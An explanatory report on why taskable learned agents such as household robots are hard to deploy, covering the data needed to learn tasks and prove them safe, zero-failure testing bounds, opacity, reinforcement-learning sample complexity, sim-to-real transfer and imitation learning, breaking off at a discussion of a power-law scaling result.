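# Data requirements and opacity as obstacles to deploying taskable learned agents

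## Taskable agents, learned policies and the two obstacles

A taskable agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks assigned by its user, rather than a single task that its builder fixed in advance. The usual examples are a household robot that sets the table in the evening and does the laundry the next morning, and a digital assistant that plans a holiday around its user's preferences. The behaviour of many such agents now comes from a neural network trained on data, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. This creates two difficulties. The agent may need a great deal of data, both to learn its tasks and to show that it does them safely. The network also consists of millions of numbers, and a person who inspects them cannot tell why the agent acted as it did.

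The term "taskable" is older than the current methods. The abstract of a 2014 award to the University of Michigan, listed in the grants database Grantome, defines "taskability" as an agent's ability to accept high-level instructions from a person and turn them into a plan of sensing, reasoning or action. *Interactive Task Learning* (Laird, Gluck and colleagues, 2017) argues that agents need this ability because people will think of more tasks than anyone can program beforehand, and most AI systems have the definition of one task built into their design. *Unifying Principles and Metrics for Safe and Assistive AI* (Srivastava, 2021) defines taskable systems by what they do for a user, without specifying how they reason or plan, so the term covers hand-written planners as well as trained networks.

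Srivastava's concern was safety, and he compared such systems with machines that have a narrow job. A robot vacuum cleaner takes almost no skill to operate. It may drag at a cable left on the floor, but people accept this because the expected damage is small. An industrial robot could do far more harm, so factories keep people out of its reach while it moves and let only skilled engineers change what it does. In both cases someone can list beforehand what the machine will do and where, and then work through what might go wrong. For a taskable agent that list would be endless. The instruction "clear the table" is harmless when the table holds dirty plates but riskier when it holds a lit candle or somebody's heart medicine, and the next instruction may be one the builder never considered. Srivastava considered it a drawback if nobody can state conditions under which a system's expected risk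 has an upper bound. Safety standards face the same problem. As Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, the requirements that apply to a kitchen robot depend on its intended use, and the intended use of a taskable robot is almost anything its owner thinks of. A manufacturer can restrict the instructions, or the people who may give them, which makes the risk easier to bound but also makes the agent less taskable.

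### From an instruction to a movement

Suppose the owner of a robot with a camera and one arm tells it to clear a table. Many times a second, the robot must turn its observations (the camera image and the positions of its joints) into the next small movement. The rule that does this is the policy. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a_t ~ π(·|s_t), meaning that the action at time t is drawn from a probability distribution that depends on the state s_t. A taskable agent also needs the instruction g as input, so its policy becomes π(·|s_t, g), which engineers call an instruction-conditioned policy. The same network can then clear the table or wipe it, depending on the instruction. A network that takes camera images and a sentence as inputs and outputs robot movements is called a vision-language-action model.

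A network that is given an instruction may not use it. Gao and colleagues report that rewording the instructions had little effect on success in LIBERO-Plus, a simulated test of robot arms under altered conditions. Their further experiments suggest that the models often ignore their instructions. A test with only one instruction can't detect this problem, because a robot that clears every table regardless of what it is told would get full marks when the instruction is to clear the table.

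There are two common ways to train the policy. In imitation learning, a person repeatedly steers the arm through the job while a computer records the images and movements, and training adjusts the network until it reproduces those movements. In reinforcement learning, the robot attempts the job itself and receives rewards, such as a point for each dish that reaches the sink and a penalty for each one that breaks. Training then makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Demonstrations contain little about what to do after dropping a fork, unless the demonstrator dropped some. Reinforcement learning supplies that experience because the robot drops forks as it learns, but on real hardware every attempt takes time, wears the equipment and often requires a person to put the dishes back.

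Laird and colleagues doubted that deep learning or reinforcement learning would be at the core of agents that people teach new tasks, because human teachers have patience for only a handful of examples. Robotics developers have nonetheless largely relied on deep learning. They pretrain a network on broad data, such as captioned images and demonstrations from many robots, and then fine-tune it on a small amount of data for the specific task.

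Both obstacles appear in a 2019 list by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues of nine challenges to using reinforcement learning in real products: learning from fixed logs, learning on the real system from few samples, large continuous ranges of states and actions, safety constraints (limits on harm that the policy must respect while it pursues its task), conditions that sensors only partly capture, vague or conflicting rewards, operators who want explanations, the need to compute in real time, and delays. The need for data is the second challenge and opacity the seventh. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues based their case on the contrast between real systems and simulators, where experience is easy to collect and a bad action harms nobody. Many real systems have no good simulator and exist in only one copy, so the policy has to learn on the system itself and behave acceptably while it learns.

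Dulac-Arnold and colleagues proposed measuring data requirements by the size of the smallest dataset from which training yields a policy above a chosen level of performance. They had no formula for explainability and suggested experiments with human judges. Their list dates from a time when the typical case was a controller for one given system, such as the cooling of a data centre, and it does not consider users who invent new tasks. It also omits the data needed to show that a finished policy is safe, although they recognised part of that problem, which is that safety violations will be very rare in a system's logs.

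### Data to learn a task, data to show that it is safe

The experience a policy needs to learn a task and the trials needed to show that it is safe are both measured in hours on a robot, but they can differ enormously in size. Gao and colleagues describe a training method, Real-Time EXPO-FT, that raised a robot's successes on four fast-moving tasks from 50 in 120 trials to 116 in 120, with at most ten minutes of practice on the robot on top of earlier demonstrations. But four failures in 120 is one in thirty, which few people would accept from a robot that carries their glasses. Showing that a robot fails less than once in a thousand tables takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, however little practice the policy needed. Better sample efficiency, meaning less experience for the same performance, therefore doesn't reduce the number of trials needed for the safety case.

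Recorded demonstrations also cannot replace new trials, because small errors move the robot's arm into positions that no recording contains. Gao and colleagues cite a comparison in which researchers measured six versions of a robot policy by their error on recorded demonstrations and their success on the real robot. The correlation between the two was weak, about 0.31 on average.

### The zero-failure bound

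Suppose the robot clears the table n times and breaks nothing. The zero-failure bound is the highest true rate of breakage that is still compatible with this record at 95% confidence. Let p be the chance of a breakage in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance that all n come out clean is (1 − p)^n. A large p makes a long clean run unlikely, and the convention is to rule out every p for which the chance of the run is below 5%. The largest p that survives is the one for which

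(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Solving for p gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), and solving for n gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, the bound is roughly 3/n and the number of clean trials is roughly 3/p. For a failure rate of 1%, the exact number is 299 trials. A robot that breaks something at one table in a hundred would have just under a 5% chance of getting through 299 tables without breaking anything. For a failure rate of one in a million, the number is about 3 million trials.

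Gao and colleagues illustrate the labour involved with AutoEval, a test station that resets the scene and scores the outcome with almost no human help. One station ran about 850 episodes of a drawer task in a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 850 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 50 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 8½ hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3½ days |
| One in a million | about 3 million | nearly 10 years |

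Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derived the same formula for small drug trials and warned against assuming a treatment is harmless because a few patients had no side effects. Robot laboratories mostly work near the top of the table. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, the Toyota Research Institute makes 50 hardware rollouts (complete runs of a policy) for each task, policy and condition. If all 50 succeed, the upper bound on the failure rate is 5.8%, or about one run in seventeen. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the calculation to reinforcement-learning policies, uses a looser standard of 90% confidence, at which about 45 episodes without a failure rule out a failure rate of 5%. All these figures assume that no run fails. A single failure raises the requirement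 for the 1% claim from 299 trials to 473.

The arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent. Fifty runs in one afternoon, with the same plates, lamp and technician, may all succeed for the same reason, in which case they provide less evidence than fifty independent trials. When the claim concerns objects the robot has never handled, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* counts objects rather than runs, so ten attempts with each of five cups are closer to five trials than to fifty.

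The policy must also stay the same throughout. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood (2000) recommended that engineers treat safety-critical software as a new program after any repair and count only the failure-free running since then. A repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removed, and the earlier record provides no evidence about the new fault. Retraining a network is also a repair, and arguably a worse one, because it may change every parameter at once. Gao and colleagues warn that a different control rate or length of observation history also alters the system under test, even if the network is unchanged.

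According to Littlewood, a reliability figure applies to a product in a particular environment and cannot be carried over to another. A learned policy can do much worse when its environment changes. In LIBERO-Plus, changes to the camera cut the success rate of one vision-language-action model, a version of OpenVLA-OFT with a single outside view, from 95.3% to 16.8%. Any number of failure-free trials with the old camera position would have failed to reveal this weakness. Such a difference between the situations in training and those in use is called a distribution shift, and the zero-failure bound does not account for it.

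### Opaque to whom

Opacity is also more than one problem, because the people who want an explanation want it for different purposes.

The robot's owner wants to know what it will do when told to "clear the table", for instance whether the arm will leave a half-full wine glass where it is. A reliable forecast is enough for this, and it need not describe the network. Srivastava suggested that querying the agent in a simulator could produce such a forecast. The developer wants to know what rule the network has learned. If the policy identifies plates by their shine, it will do well in the test kitchen but badly in a house with matt plates, and the developer would like to find this out before selling the robot.

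After a breakage, an investigator wants to know what caused that particular event. Gao and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The log records the miss but doesn't show whether the position estimate was out of date, the grasp was unsuitable or the movement was late, and each of these needs a different repair. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues thought it essential that operators be able to trace an error afterwards.

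The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes a similar distinction between "operational" explainability, for the person who works with the system, and "development & post-ops" explainability. For fully autonomous flights, EASA sees no need for explanations to the end user, because there is none. Developers and investigators still need explanations, and their needs will matter more as the rules widen, since a later EASA draft covers reinforcement learning and operations with no human user present. An explanation that is useful to one of these people may also be useless to another. For example, a robot could give its owner a fluent reason for leaving the wine glass that has no connection with anything the network computed.

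### What opacity adds to the cost of testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli described black-box testing as feeding a program inputs and checking its outputs without examining its internal structure. This is the only way to test a policy that nobody can read. Nobody can show from the policy's workings that success with plates carries over to bowls, or from one kitchen to the next, so the policy has to be tested with bowls and in the next kitchen. To rule out a 1% failure rate for each of 20 tasks in each of five kinds of kitchen, a manufacturer would need 29,900 trials without a failure, which would take 35 days on a station as fast as AutoEval. If the manufacturer issued a new version every month, the station could not finish testing one version before the next came out.

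Testers can run fewer trials if they draw tasks at random, in proportion to how often owners request them. Then 299 trials without a failure are enough for the overall failure rate. But an agent with an overall failure rate of 1% could still fail every time at a task that makes up one request in a hundred, and nobody knows how often owners will request tasks they haven't yet thought of.

Testing alone cannot show that a system meets the low failure rates aviation demands. Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see one failure in a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. It would take over a million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with ten thousand. The same arithmetic, in miles, is central to the dispute over self-driving cars. Littlewood added that such results limit what anyone can show before a system goes into service, not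 how reliable it is, and that recent airliners had proved as reliable as their makers claimed.

Littlewood also saw a way to reduce the testing needed for some systems, and it gives an idea of how much legibility can help. Engineers pair a complicated main system with a backup simple enough for someone to prove correct. If the main system fails once in 10,000 demands, and there is an independent 1% chance that the backup has a flaw despite the proof, the pair fails at most once in a million demands. At 95% confidence, the engineers then need a good proof and about 30,000 trials without a failure, instead of the 3 million trials that testing alone would require. For the table-clearing robot, a cap on the arm's speed and grip force could be such a backup. It would not stop the robot from throwing away an unfinished letter, because nobody has a simple, provable test for what counts as rubbish.

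## Game and control agents trained by trial and error in simulators

Reinforcement learning has had its best-known successes in games and simulators. Most of the agents that achieved them practiced far more than a real robot could. They needed so much practice because of the method itself, and some of the causes get worse outside the simulator.

### Rare rewards, long sequences and noise

Suppose the table-clearing robot receives one point when the table is empty and nothing before that. If the job takes 20 correct choices in a row, with four options each time, a policy that acts at random will succeed about once in a trillion attempts. Until it succeeds, it has no reward to learn from. The Atari game Freeway has a milder form of this problem. The player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only when the chicken reaches the other side. According to *DyMoDreamer* (2025), a random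 policy will almost surely score nothing in the amount of play a standard test allows.

Once a reward arrives, the agent has to work out which of its actions earned it, a problem known as credit assignment. A match of the team game Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes, and OpenAI's agent made some 20,000 moves in one. Many methods deal with this by learning a value Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s. The correct values satisfy the equation

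Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q*(s′, a′)],

where E stands for an average, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the next actions a′, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In its simplest form, learning nudges the left side towards the right. Each update therefore carries information about a reward back by one step, and an action 500 steps earlier gets its share only after all the values in between have changed.

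The agent also sees only the consequences of its own actions. If it keeps repeating one way to score, it can miss a better one, but most new actions it tries score worse. The result depends partly on luck. In *NASDAQ* (2026), five training runs of the same method on Freeway averaged 13 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 25, compared with an average of about 30 for people.

Frequent rewards can still be noisy. If one grasp succeeds in 52% of attempts and another in 50%, the robot has to try each about 4,800 times before the difference is statistically significant at the usual 95% level. A difference half as large takes four times as many attempts. Each update to the network uses only a small batch of such outcomes, so many updates push the policy in the wrong direction. *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025) reduces the noise with a common method, subtracting a learned prediction of the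 reward from the actual reward and learning from the difference.

### How much experience is enough

For small problems there is a formula. It concerns a decision problem with S possible states and A possible actions in each, where every step brings a known reward between 0 and 1. The discount factor γ makes a reward k steps away worth γ^k of an immediate one. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37%, and no policy can collect more than 1/(1 − γ) = 100 points in total. The aim is a policy whose expected total, from any starting state, falls short of the best possible by at most ε points. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, show that the number of samples this takes is of the order of

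SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²),

apart from a logarithmic factor. A sample is one observation of where an action led. The method behind the result is to try every action in every state equally often, count the outcomes, and compute the best policy for a world with those frequencies. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, had already proved matching upper and lower bounds for the closely related problem of estimating the value of every action. A cleverer algorithm therefore can't do much better on all problems of this kind.

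With 1,000 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1 (1% of the highest possible total), SA is 10,000 and 1/(1 − γ)³ is a million, so the formula gives 10 billion samples. A robot that acts ten times a second would need 32 years to collect them. This estimate ignores constant factors. With the constants that Azar and colleagues proved sufficient, a guarantee at 95% confidence would take about a thousand times as many samples.

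The factor SA appears because the agent must try every action in every state, and the ε² comes from the same averaging as in the example of the two grasps. The horizon is cubed partly because small errors about single steps build up over a long run, and partly because a longer horizon raises the highest possible total, which makes a fixed ε a smaller fraction of it. A crude analysis gives a fourth power because it ignores that random gains and losses along the way partly cancel. With γ = 0.9 and the same 1% accuracy, the example needs a billion samples, so a horizon ten times as long requires ten times as many.

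The formula is too optimistic for a real robot because it assumes a simulator that can start from any state on request, which removes the problem of exploration. In another respect it is too pessimistic, because it treats every state as unrelated to the others. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a kitchen make over a million states, and no agent could visit them all. A neural network can apply what it learned from one plate to the next, although there is no comparable guarantee that it will do so correctly.

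### Thousands of years of play

The agents that made reinforcement learning famous faced problems far too large for this formula, and their developers got enough data by running many copies of a simulator at once. DQN, the DeepMind system that learned dozens of Atari games from the screen image, trained on 200 million frames of each game, according to *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021). That is about 39 days of continuous play. AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, first imitated human players. Each version shown in early 2019 then played for up to 200 years of game time within two weeks. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at Dota 2 in April 2019, had by then played for about 45,000 years of game time in ten months, by OpenAI's count.

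OpenAI also trained a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube, using about 13,000 years of simulated experience. A thousand real hands practicing without interruption would have needed about 13 years to gather as much. All of this experience went into learning to move the fingers, because a conventional program worked out which faces to turn. The real hand solved the cube in 20% of attempts from the hardest starting positions and in 60% from easier ones.

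Nobody could inspect any of these networks and find the reasons for a move. This hardly mattered for the game agents, because the worst outcome was a lost match. However, people later found positions in which superhuman Go programs blunder.

### Human scores after two hours of Atari

Those totals date from 2019 or earlier, and agents now need far less practice for some games. The usual test is Atari 100k, which allows an agent 100,000 decisions per game. The agent holds each action for four frames, so this is 400,000 frames, or about two hours of play. The score is (A − R)/(H − R), where A is the agent's points, R is a random policy's points, and H is the average points of people who practised under the same limit. Random play scores 0 on this scale and the human average is 1.

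*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* introduced EfficientZero, the first agent to beat people on both mean and median score across 26 Atari games with so little data. DQN had reached a lower median with 500 times as much data.

| Agent | Year | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, with 500 times the data | 2015 | 2.20 | 0.96 |
| SimPLe | 2019 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 1.90 | 1.16 |
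| DreamerV3 | 2023 | 1.25 | 0.49 |
| BBF | 2023 | 2.25 | 0.92 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 2.43 | 1.29 |
| DyMoDreamer | 2025 | 1.57 | 0.71 |
| Stabilised Q-learning | 2026 | 1.80 | 1.05 |

Some of the progress came from using each experience more often. DQN updates its network once every four decisions, while BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster") works best with eight updates per decision, or 32 times as many (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026, *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*). But a network that keeps training on the same few games overfits to them and adapts more slowly to new experience. BBF counters this by periodically resetting parts of its network.

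EfficientZero and the Dreamer agents instead learn a world model, a network that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. The agent plays for a while, trains the world model on the recorded play, and then practises on the model's predictions, which uses no game time. DreamerV3 practises on predicted sequences of 15 steps, while EfficientZero searches through possible futures before each move. Prediction errors accumulate with every step, which limits how far ahead either agent can usefully look. In *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026), after training on 10 million frames of the game Alien, DQN scored 925 points and DreamerV3 scored 4,838, while the human average is about 7,100. A successor, Dreamer 4 (2025), learned to mine diamonds in Minecraft from recordings of human play alone, though it reached a diamond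 in fewer than 1% of its attempts.

The highest median in the table dates from 2024, and much of the later work deals with noise. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) argues that noisy value estimates slow learning in a way that better reuse of data can't fix, because they lead the agent to choose worse actions and so collect less informative experience. The method averages the estimates of several networks, and it beat the human score in 14 games. Feigenbaum and colleagues combined five copies of BBF in a similar way. The average over the middle half of the scores rose from 0.84 to 0.96, with about eight times as much computation. A single network of about the same total size did worse than the original, at 0.72, and took 14 times as much computation to train.

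Reducing the experience an agent needs can increase the computing it needs. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reports how long it takes to retrain two world-model agents on one graphics card, using two hours of play per game. DreamerV3 takes about four hours per game, and DIAMOND, which has a somewhat higher mean score, takes about 145. For a robot, the extra computing may be worthwhile because it is usually cheaper than hardware and staff.

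"Human level" also needs qualification. In the game-by-game results of *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the agent beats the human average in 15 of the 26 games. Its normalised Breakout score is nearly 14 times the human score, and that game alone accounts for over a fifth of the mean score. The agent scores 100 points in Private Eye, where people score about 70,000, and zero in Freeway. The benchmark's designers had also left out games that require advanced exploration or memory. Work on harder games still uses the old training budgets. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), for example, trains for 200 million frames on each of ten challenging games.

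### Adding delays and faults to the simulator

Unlike the games in this benchmark, which are deterministic and respond to controls at once, robots have motors that lag and sensors that fail. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) measured how such difficulties affect learning. They trained two leading algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and walking with a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. Each algorithm trained on each task for 30,000 episodes with five random seeds. The researchers added the difficulties one at a time and then in combination.

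The "easy" combination delayed observations and actions by three time steps and rewards by ten. It added a little random noise to both observations and actions, gave each sensor a 1% chance of sticking or dropping out for a step, and padded the observations with ten meaningless numbers. It also varied one physical property of the body or its joints from episode to episode. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues had chosen settings that, one at a time, left the score close to its best. The combination left out safety constraints, which raise problems of their own. These are the average scores for D4PG, out of a maximum of 1,000:

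| Added difficulties | Cart and pole | Walker | Four-legged | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 860 | 983 | 999 | 934 |
| Easy | 482 | 514 | 788 | 103 |
| Medium | 175 | 75 | 268 | 1.3 |
| Hard | 108 | 60 | 281 | 1.3 |

DMPO did worse on the humanoid, falling from 788 to 1.3 at the easy setting. These agents trained with the difficulties present, so the low scores mean they failed to learn the task within the training budget. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also took policies trained in perfect conditions and then changed properties such as limb length or friction. In many instances the policy failed completely.

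The humanoid's drop in performance may come partly from the choice of settings. Its joints have a damping of 0.1 by default, and even the easy setting raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8, whereas the walker's thighs grew by at most a ninth. The algorithms also had no special means of handling delays or faulty sensors. The experiment is good evidence that small difficulties add up, but weaker evidence about what a method built for them could do. It does not address opacity, because explainability was the only one of the nine challenges that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues did not turn into a test.

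### From the simulator to the robot

The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when a policy moves from a simulator to the physical world. A simulator has to assume values for friction, weight, motor strength and delay, and the policy will learn to exploit any that are wrong. If the simulated floor grips better than the real one, the policy may learn a gait that depends on the extra grip. Engineers without a simulator can train one on recorded data, but Jeen (2024) warns in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* that such a model is always approximate and can be badly wrong about situations outside the recordings.

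The most common remedy is domain randomisation, in which each simulated episode uses new values for properties such as friction, weight and delay, drawn randomly from a chosen range. A policy that does well across the whole range should also work on the real robot, provided the real values lie within it. A policy with memory can also infer the robot's properties from its first few movements and adjust. For the Rubik's cube hand, OpenAI widened the ranges automatically whenever the policy performed well on the current ones, which helps to explain the 13,000 years of simulated training. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also found that wider ranges slowed learning on all their tasks. Domain randomisation thus replaces scarce data from the real robot with a larger amount of simulated data.

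This works well for walking because most of the simulator's errors are in a few numbers. A legged robot consists of rigid parts with known dimensions, and it touches the world mainly at its feet. The main unknowns about the floor are its friction, firmness and slope, all of which a program can vary. The robot can also correct a bad step with the next one, and a bad step matters less with four legs than with two. In the 2020 experiment, the four-legged robot kept 79% of its score at the easy setting, and the humanoid kept 11%.

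A towel is much harder to simulate. It can bend anywhere, fold over and rub against itself, and its shape depends on how it fell. Simulators approximate it with a mesh of points, but the mesh differs from a real towel in ways that no setting for stiffness or friction can fix. Randomising those settings produces many different simulated towels, possibly none of which behaves like a real one. The robot also has to judge the towel's shape from camera images that show only part of it, whereas a walking robot can rely largely on sensors in its joints. Wang and colleagues expect simulators for everyday housework to be hard to build. Even with rigid objects, one controller they cite needed nearly 100 million interactions to learn to turn objects of varied shapes in a robot hand by sight.

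Neither obstacle has prevented the deployment of learned walking. In 2024 Boston Dynamics added a network trained by reinforcement learning in simulation to the walking software of its commercial robot Spot. The network works alongside a conventional controller, and the customer chooses where the robot goes but not how it places its feet. These limits make the network much easier to test than a policy that accepts any household instruction.

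### One agent for many tasks

In theory, a taskable agent could learn additional tasks with little extra data. The 10 billion samples in the earlier example record where each action leads, which doesn't depend on the task. Given the rewards for a new task, the agent can compute a policy from the same samples. With the constants of Azar and colleagues, a guarantee that covers 1,000 tasks at once requires only about 50% more samples than a guarantee for one, because the requirement grows logarithmically with the number of tasks. However, the tasks must share the same states and actions, and someone must specify the rewards for each.

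Real agents mostly visit situations that matter for their training task rather than sampling every action in every state, so their world models may be poor elsewhere. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* tests this by freezing a trained agent's world model, training a new policy inside it and running that policy in the real game. As the title indicates, an agent can play Pong well with a weak world model. Jeen found a similar weakness in methods that learn from recorded experience before receiving a task. He deleted every leftward move from recordings of a simple maze, then asked the agent to reach two different goals. A standard method overrated the moves it had never seen and reached neither goal, while a version that marked down unfamiliar moves reached both. The overestimates grew as the number of recordings fell, which is when a user would most want to rely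 on the estimates.

DeepMind's XLand project (2021) trained agents on as many tasks as possible. XLand generates simulated three-dimensional worlds and games, such as hide and seek or bringing one object next to another. The final agents each trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million tasks, which would take over 600 years at ten steps a second. But the average was only about 59,000 steps per task, fewer than the 100,000 that the Atari 100k benchmark allows for a single game. An XLand agent learned some difficult new tasks with half an hour of further training, while an agent that started from scratch learned nothing on them.

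The saving depends on how much the tasks have in common. XLand's worlds share their physics and objects, whereas Atari games share little beyond the screen and the joystick. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) trained one model on all the games in Atari 100k and reached 110.4% of the human score, against 114.2% for STORM, a world-model method that trains a separate agent for each game. The shared model used half the storage, but it still needed 100,000 steps of every game.

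AdA, DeepMind's 2023 Adaptive Agent, trained on a much larger version of XLand and learned to adapt to new tasks without further changes to its network. It attempts a task several times, keeps the earlier attempts in memory and uses them to do better. On tasks that were not in its training, it improved within a handful of attempts, about as quickly as people did. Training such an agent takes enormous resources, but the developer does it only once, in simulation. The attempts at each new task happen in the user's surroundings, where early mistakes might cause damage, such as a broken glass in a kitchen.

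## Robot arms trained on human demonstrations

A robot can learn to walk almost entirely in a simulator, but simulated towels differ too much from real ones for it to learn folding the same way. Developers of robot arms therefore rely mostly on imitation learning, which requires people to demonstrate the tasks.

### Where the recordings come from

Developers of language models could start with text that people had already written for other purposes. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the newsletter Construction Physics cites an estimate of around 300 trillion tokens for all good, accessible text. This text needs no separate labels, because a model can train by predicting each word from the ones before it. The equivalent for a robot is a recording that pairs every camera image with the movement that followed, and until recently almost nobody had a reason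 to make such recordings. Cooking videos are plentiful, but they don't show how hard the cook gripped the knife or which motor commands would make a robot arm do the same. According to another newsletter, Understanding AI, the largest open dataset of robots performing tasks contains 3,500 hours of recordings.

The traditional way to collect more demonstrations is teleoperation, in which a person steers a real robot with hand controls or a virtual-reality headset. The robot can perform the recorded movements, because it has just done so. But every hour of data requires a robot and an operator, the operator often can't feel what the gripper touches, and only part of the footage is useful.

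Handheld grippers let people record demonstrations without a robot. The collector does a chore with a pair of robot-like pincers, each with a camera, and software works out from the images where the pincers went and how far they opened. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections*, collected about 1,000 hours of their data this way. Over 100 collectors folded and sorted 5,000 different garments in more than 200 homes. A laboratory with a few robots could not easily match that variety of garments and homes.

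The cheapest method is to film people at work. In May 2026 the startup Shift offered to clean any apartment in New York City for free. Its cleaners wore cameras under the brims of their caps, and Shift planned to sell the recordings to robotics companies. Film of people contains no robot movements to imitate, but it can train a model to predict video. NVIDIA's GR00T 2, announced in November 2026, predicts the next few seconds of video together with the robot's movements, so it can learn the video prediction from such film. According to Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots a hacer* (2026), the model trained on 402,730 hours of video from head-mounted cameras, 10,184 hours from handheld grippers and 23,500 hours of teleoperation. The average score on 72 tasks with a real robot rose from 50% to 70% as NVIDIA added human video, according to 易's *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (2026).

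### Why small errors compound

Suppose a robot folds a towel in T steps. At each step it makes a wrong movement with probability ε, as long as the situation resembles the demonstrations. If the mistakes had no further consequences, the expected number would be εT. But a wrong movement can leave the towel in a heap that no demonstrator ever produced, and the policy has never learned what to do with such a heap. In the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. A first mistake at step t then spoils T − t + 1 steps. The chance that the first mistake happens at any particular step is at most ε, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most

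ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2.

If a policy's mistakes compound, the maximum number it can be expected to make grows with the square of the task's length. At ten movements a second, a 20-second towel fold has 200 steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand steps, the policy would average 0.2 mistakes per towel if mistakes stayed isolated, but up to 20 if they compounded. For a task twice as long, the figures would be 0.4 and up to 80.

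Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound as εT² and note that total error does grow this way in some problems. They propose an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The policy runs, the expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action, and training starts again on the old and new data together. Repeating this cycle teaches the policy how to act in the situations its own actions lead to.

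With this procedure the bound falls to uεT, where ε is now the error rate in situations the policy itself reaches. The factor u is the most harm a single wrong movement can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It is small for a crumpled towel, which the expert can shake out, but large for a dropped wine glass, which the expert can't repair. When u is as large as T, the new bound is no better than the old one, so corrections help most where mistakes are reversible.

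*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proved that plain imitation can also keep the error proportional to T. The proof requires that a single policy is used for all steps, that this policy can represent the demonstrator's behaviour exactly, that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, and that training penalises the policy for giving the demonstrator's action a low probability. Under these conditions, corrections bring no general advantage.

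Robot arms fit this theory poorly because their movements vary continuously. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), results of this kind require the policy to match the expert more closely than is feasible with continuous actions. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system is stable. This happens because the policy reacts to the results of its own errors. One remedy is to collect demonstrations that cover a wide range of situations, including awkward ones. Another, analysed in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, is to have the policy choose a short sequence of movements and carry it out before reacting again.

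### A household robot that needed corrections

Xu and colleagues trained a two-armed robot to fold clothes, trying both more demonstrations and more corrections. The robot succeeded in 34% of attempts with 30 hours of demonstrations and in 84% with 120 hours. Another 40 hours brought no improvement (82%).

They then started with a version of the policy that succeeded 58% of the time. Operators watched it work, took control whenever it got stuck, fixed the problem and handed control back. Three rounds of training on these corrections, mixed with the original demonstrations, raised the success rate to 74%, 82% and then 93%. Xu and colleagues conclude that the failures remaining after 120 hours came from situations that the policy gets into but no expert would demonstrate.

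The result fits DAgger's logic well, but the figures don't show how many hours of demonstrations would match an hour of corrections, because the 58% policy had trained on ten sub-tasks and was not the 84% policy from the first experiment. The teleoperators also followed a standard procedure for each sub-task, so the last 40 hours of demonstrations may have failed to help because they contained little that was new, and more varied ones might have worked better.

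Corrections also add to the testing needed, because each round produces a new policy and, under Littlewood's rule for repaired software, the count of failure-free trials restarts at zero.

### GEN-0 and the power law

The robotics company Generalist pretrains one model on recordings of a wide range of human activities. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025) describes a dataset of 270,000 hours, collected in thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces and growing by more than 10,000 hours a week.

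Generalist pretrained versions of the model on different amounts of this data and fine-tuned them all on the same 16 sets of tasks. It then measured how well each version predicted the next movement in recordings it had not seen. The error followed a power law,

L(D) = (D_c/D)^α,

where D is the amount of pretraining data, L is the prediction error, and D_c and α are constants fitted to the results for each set of tasks. Halving the error takes 2^(1/α) times as much data, so the cost of progress depends heavily on α. Two illustrative values show how much:

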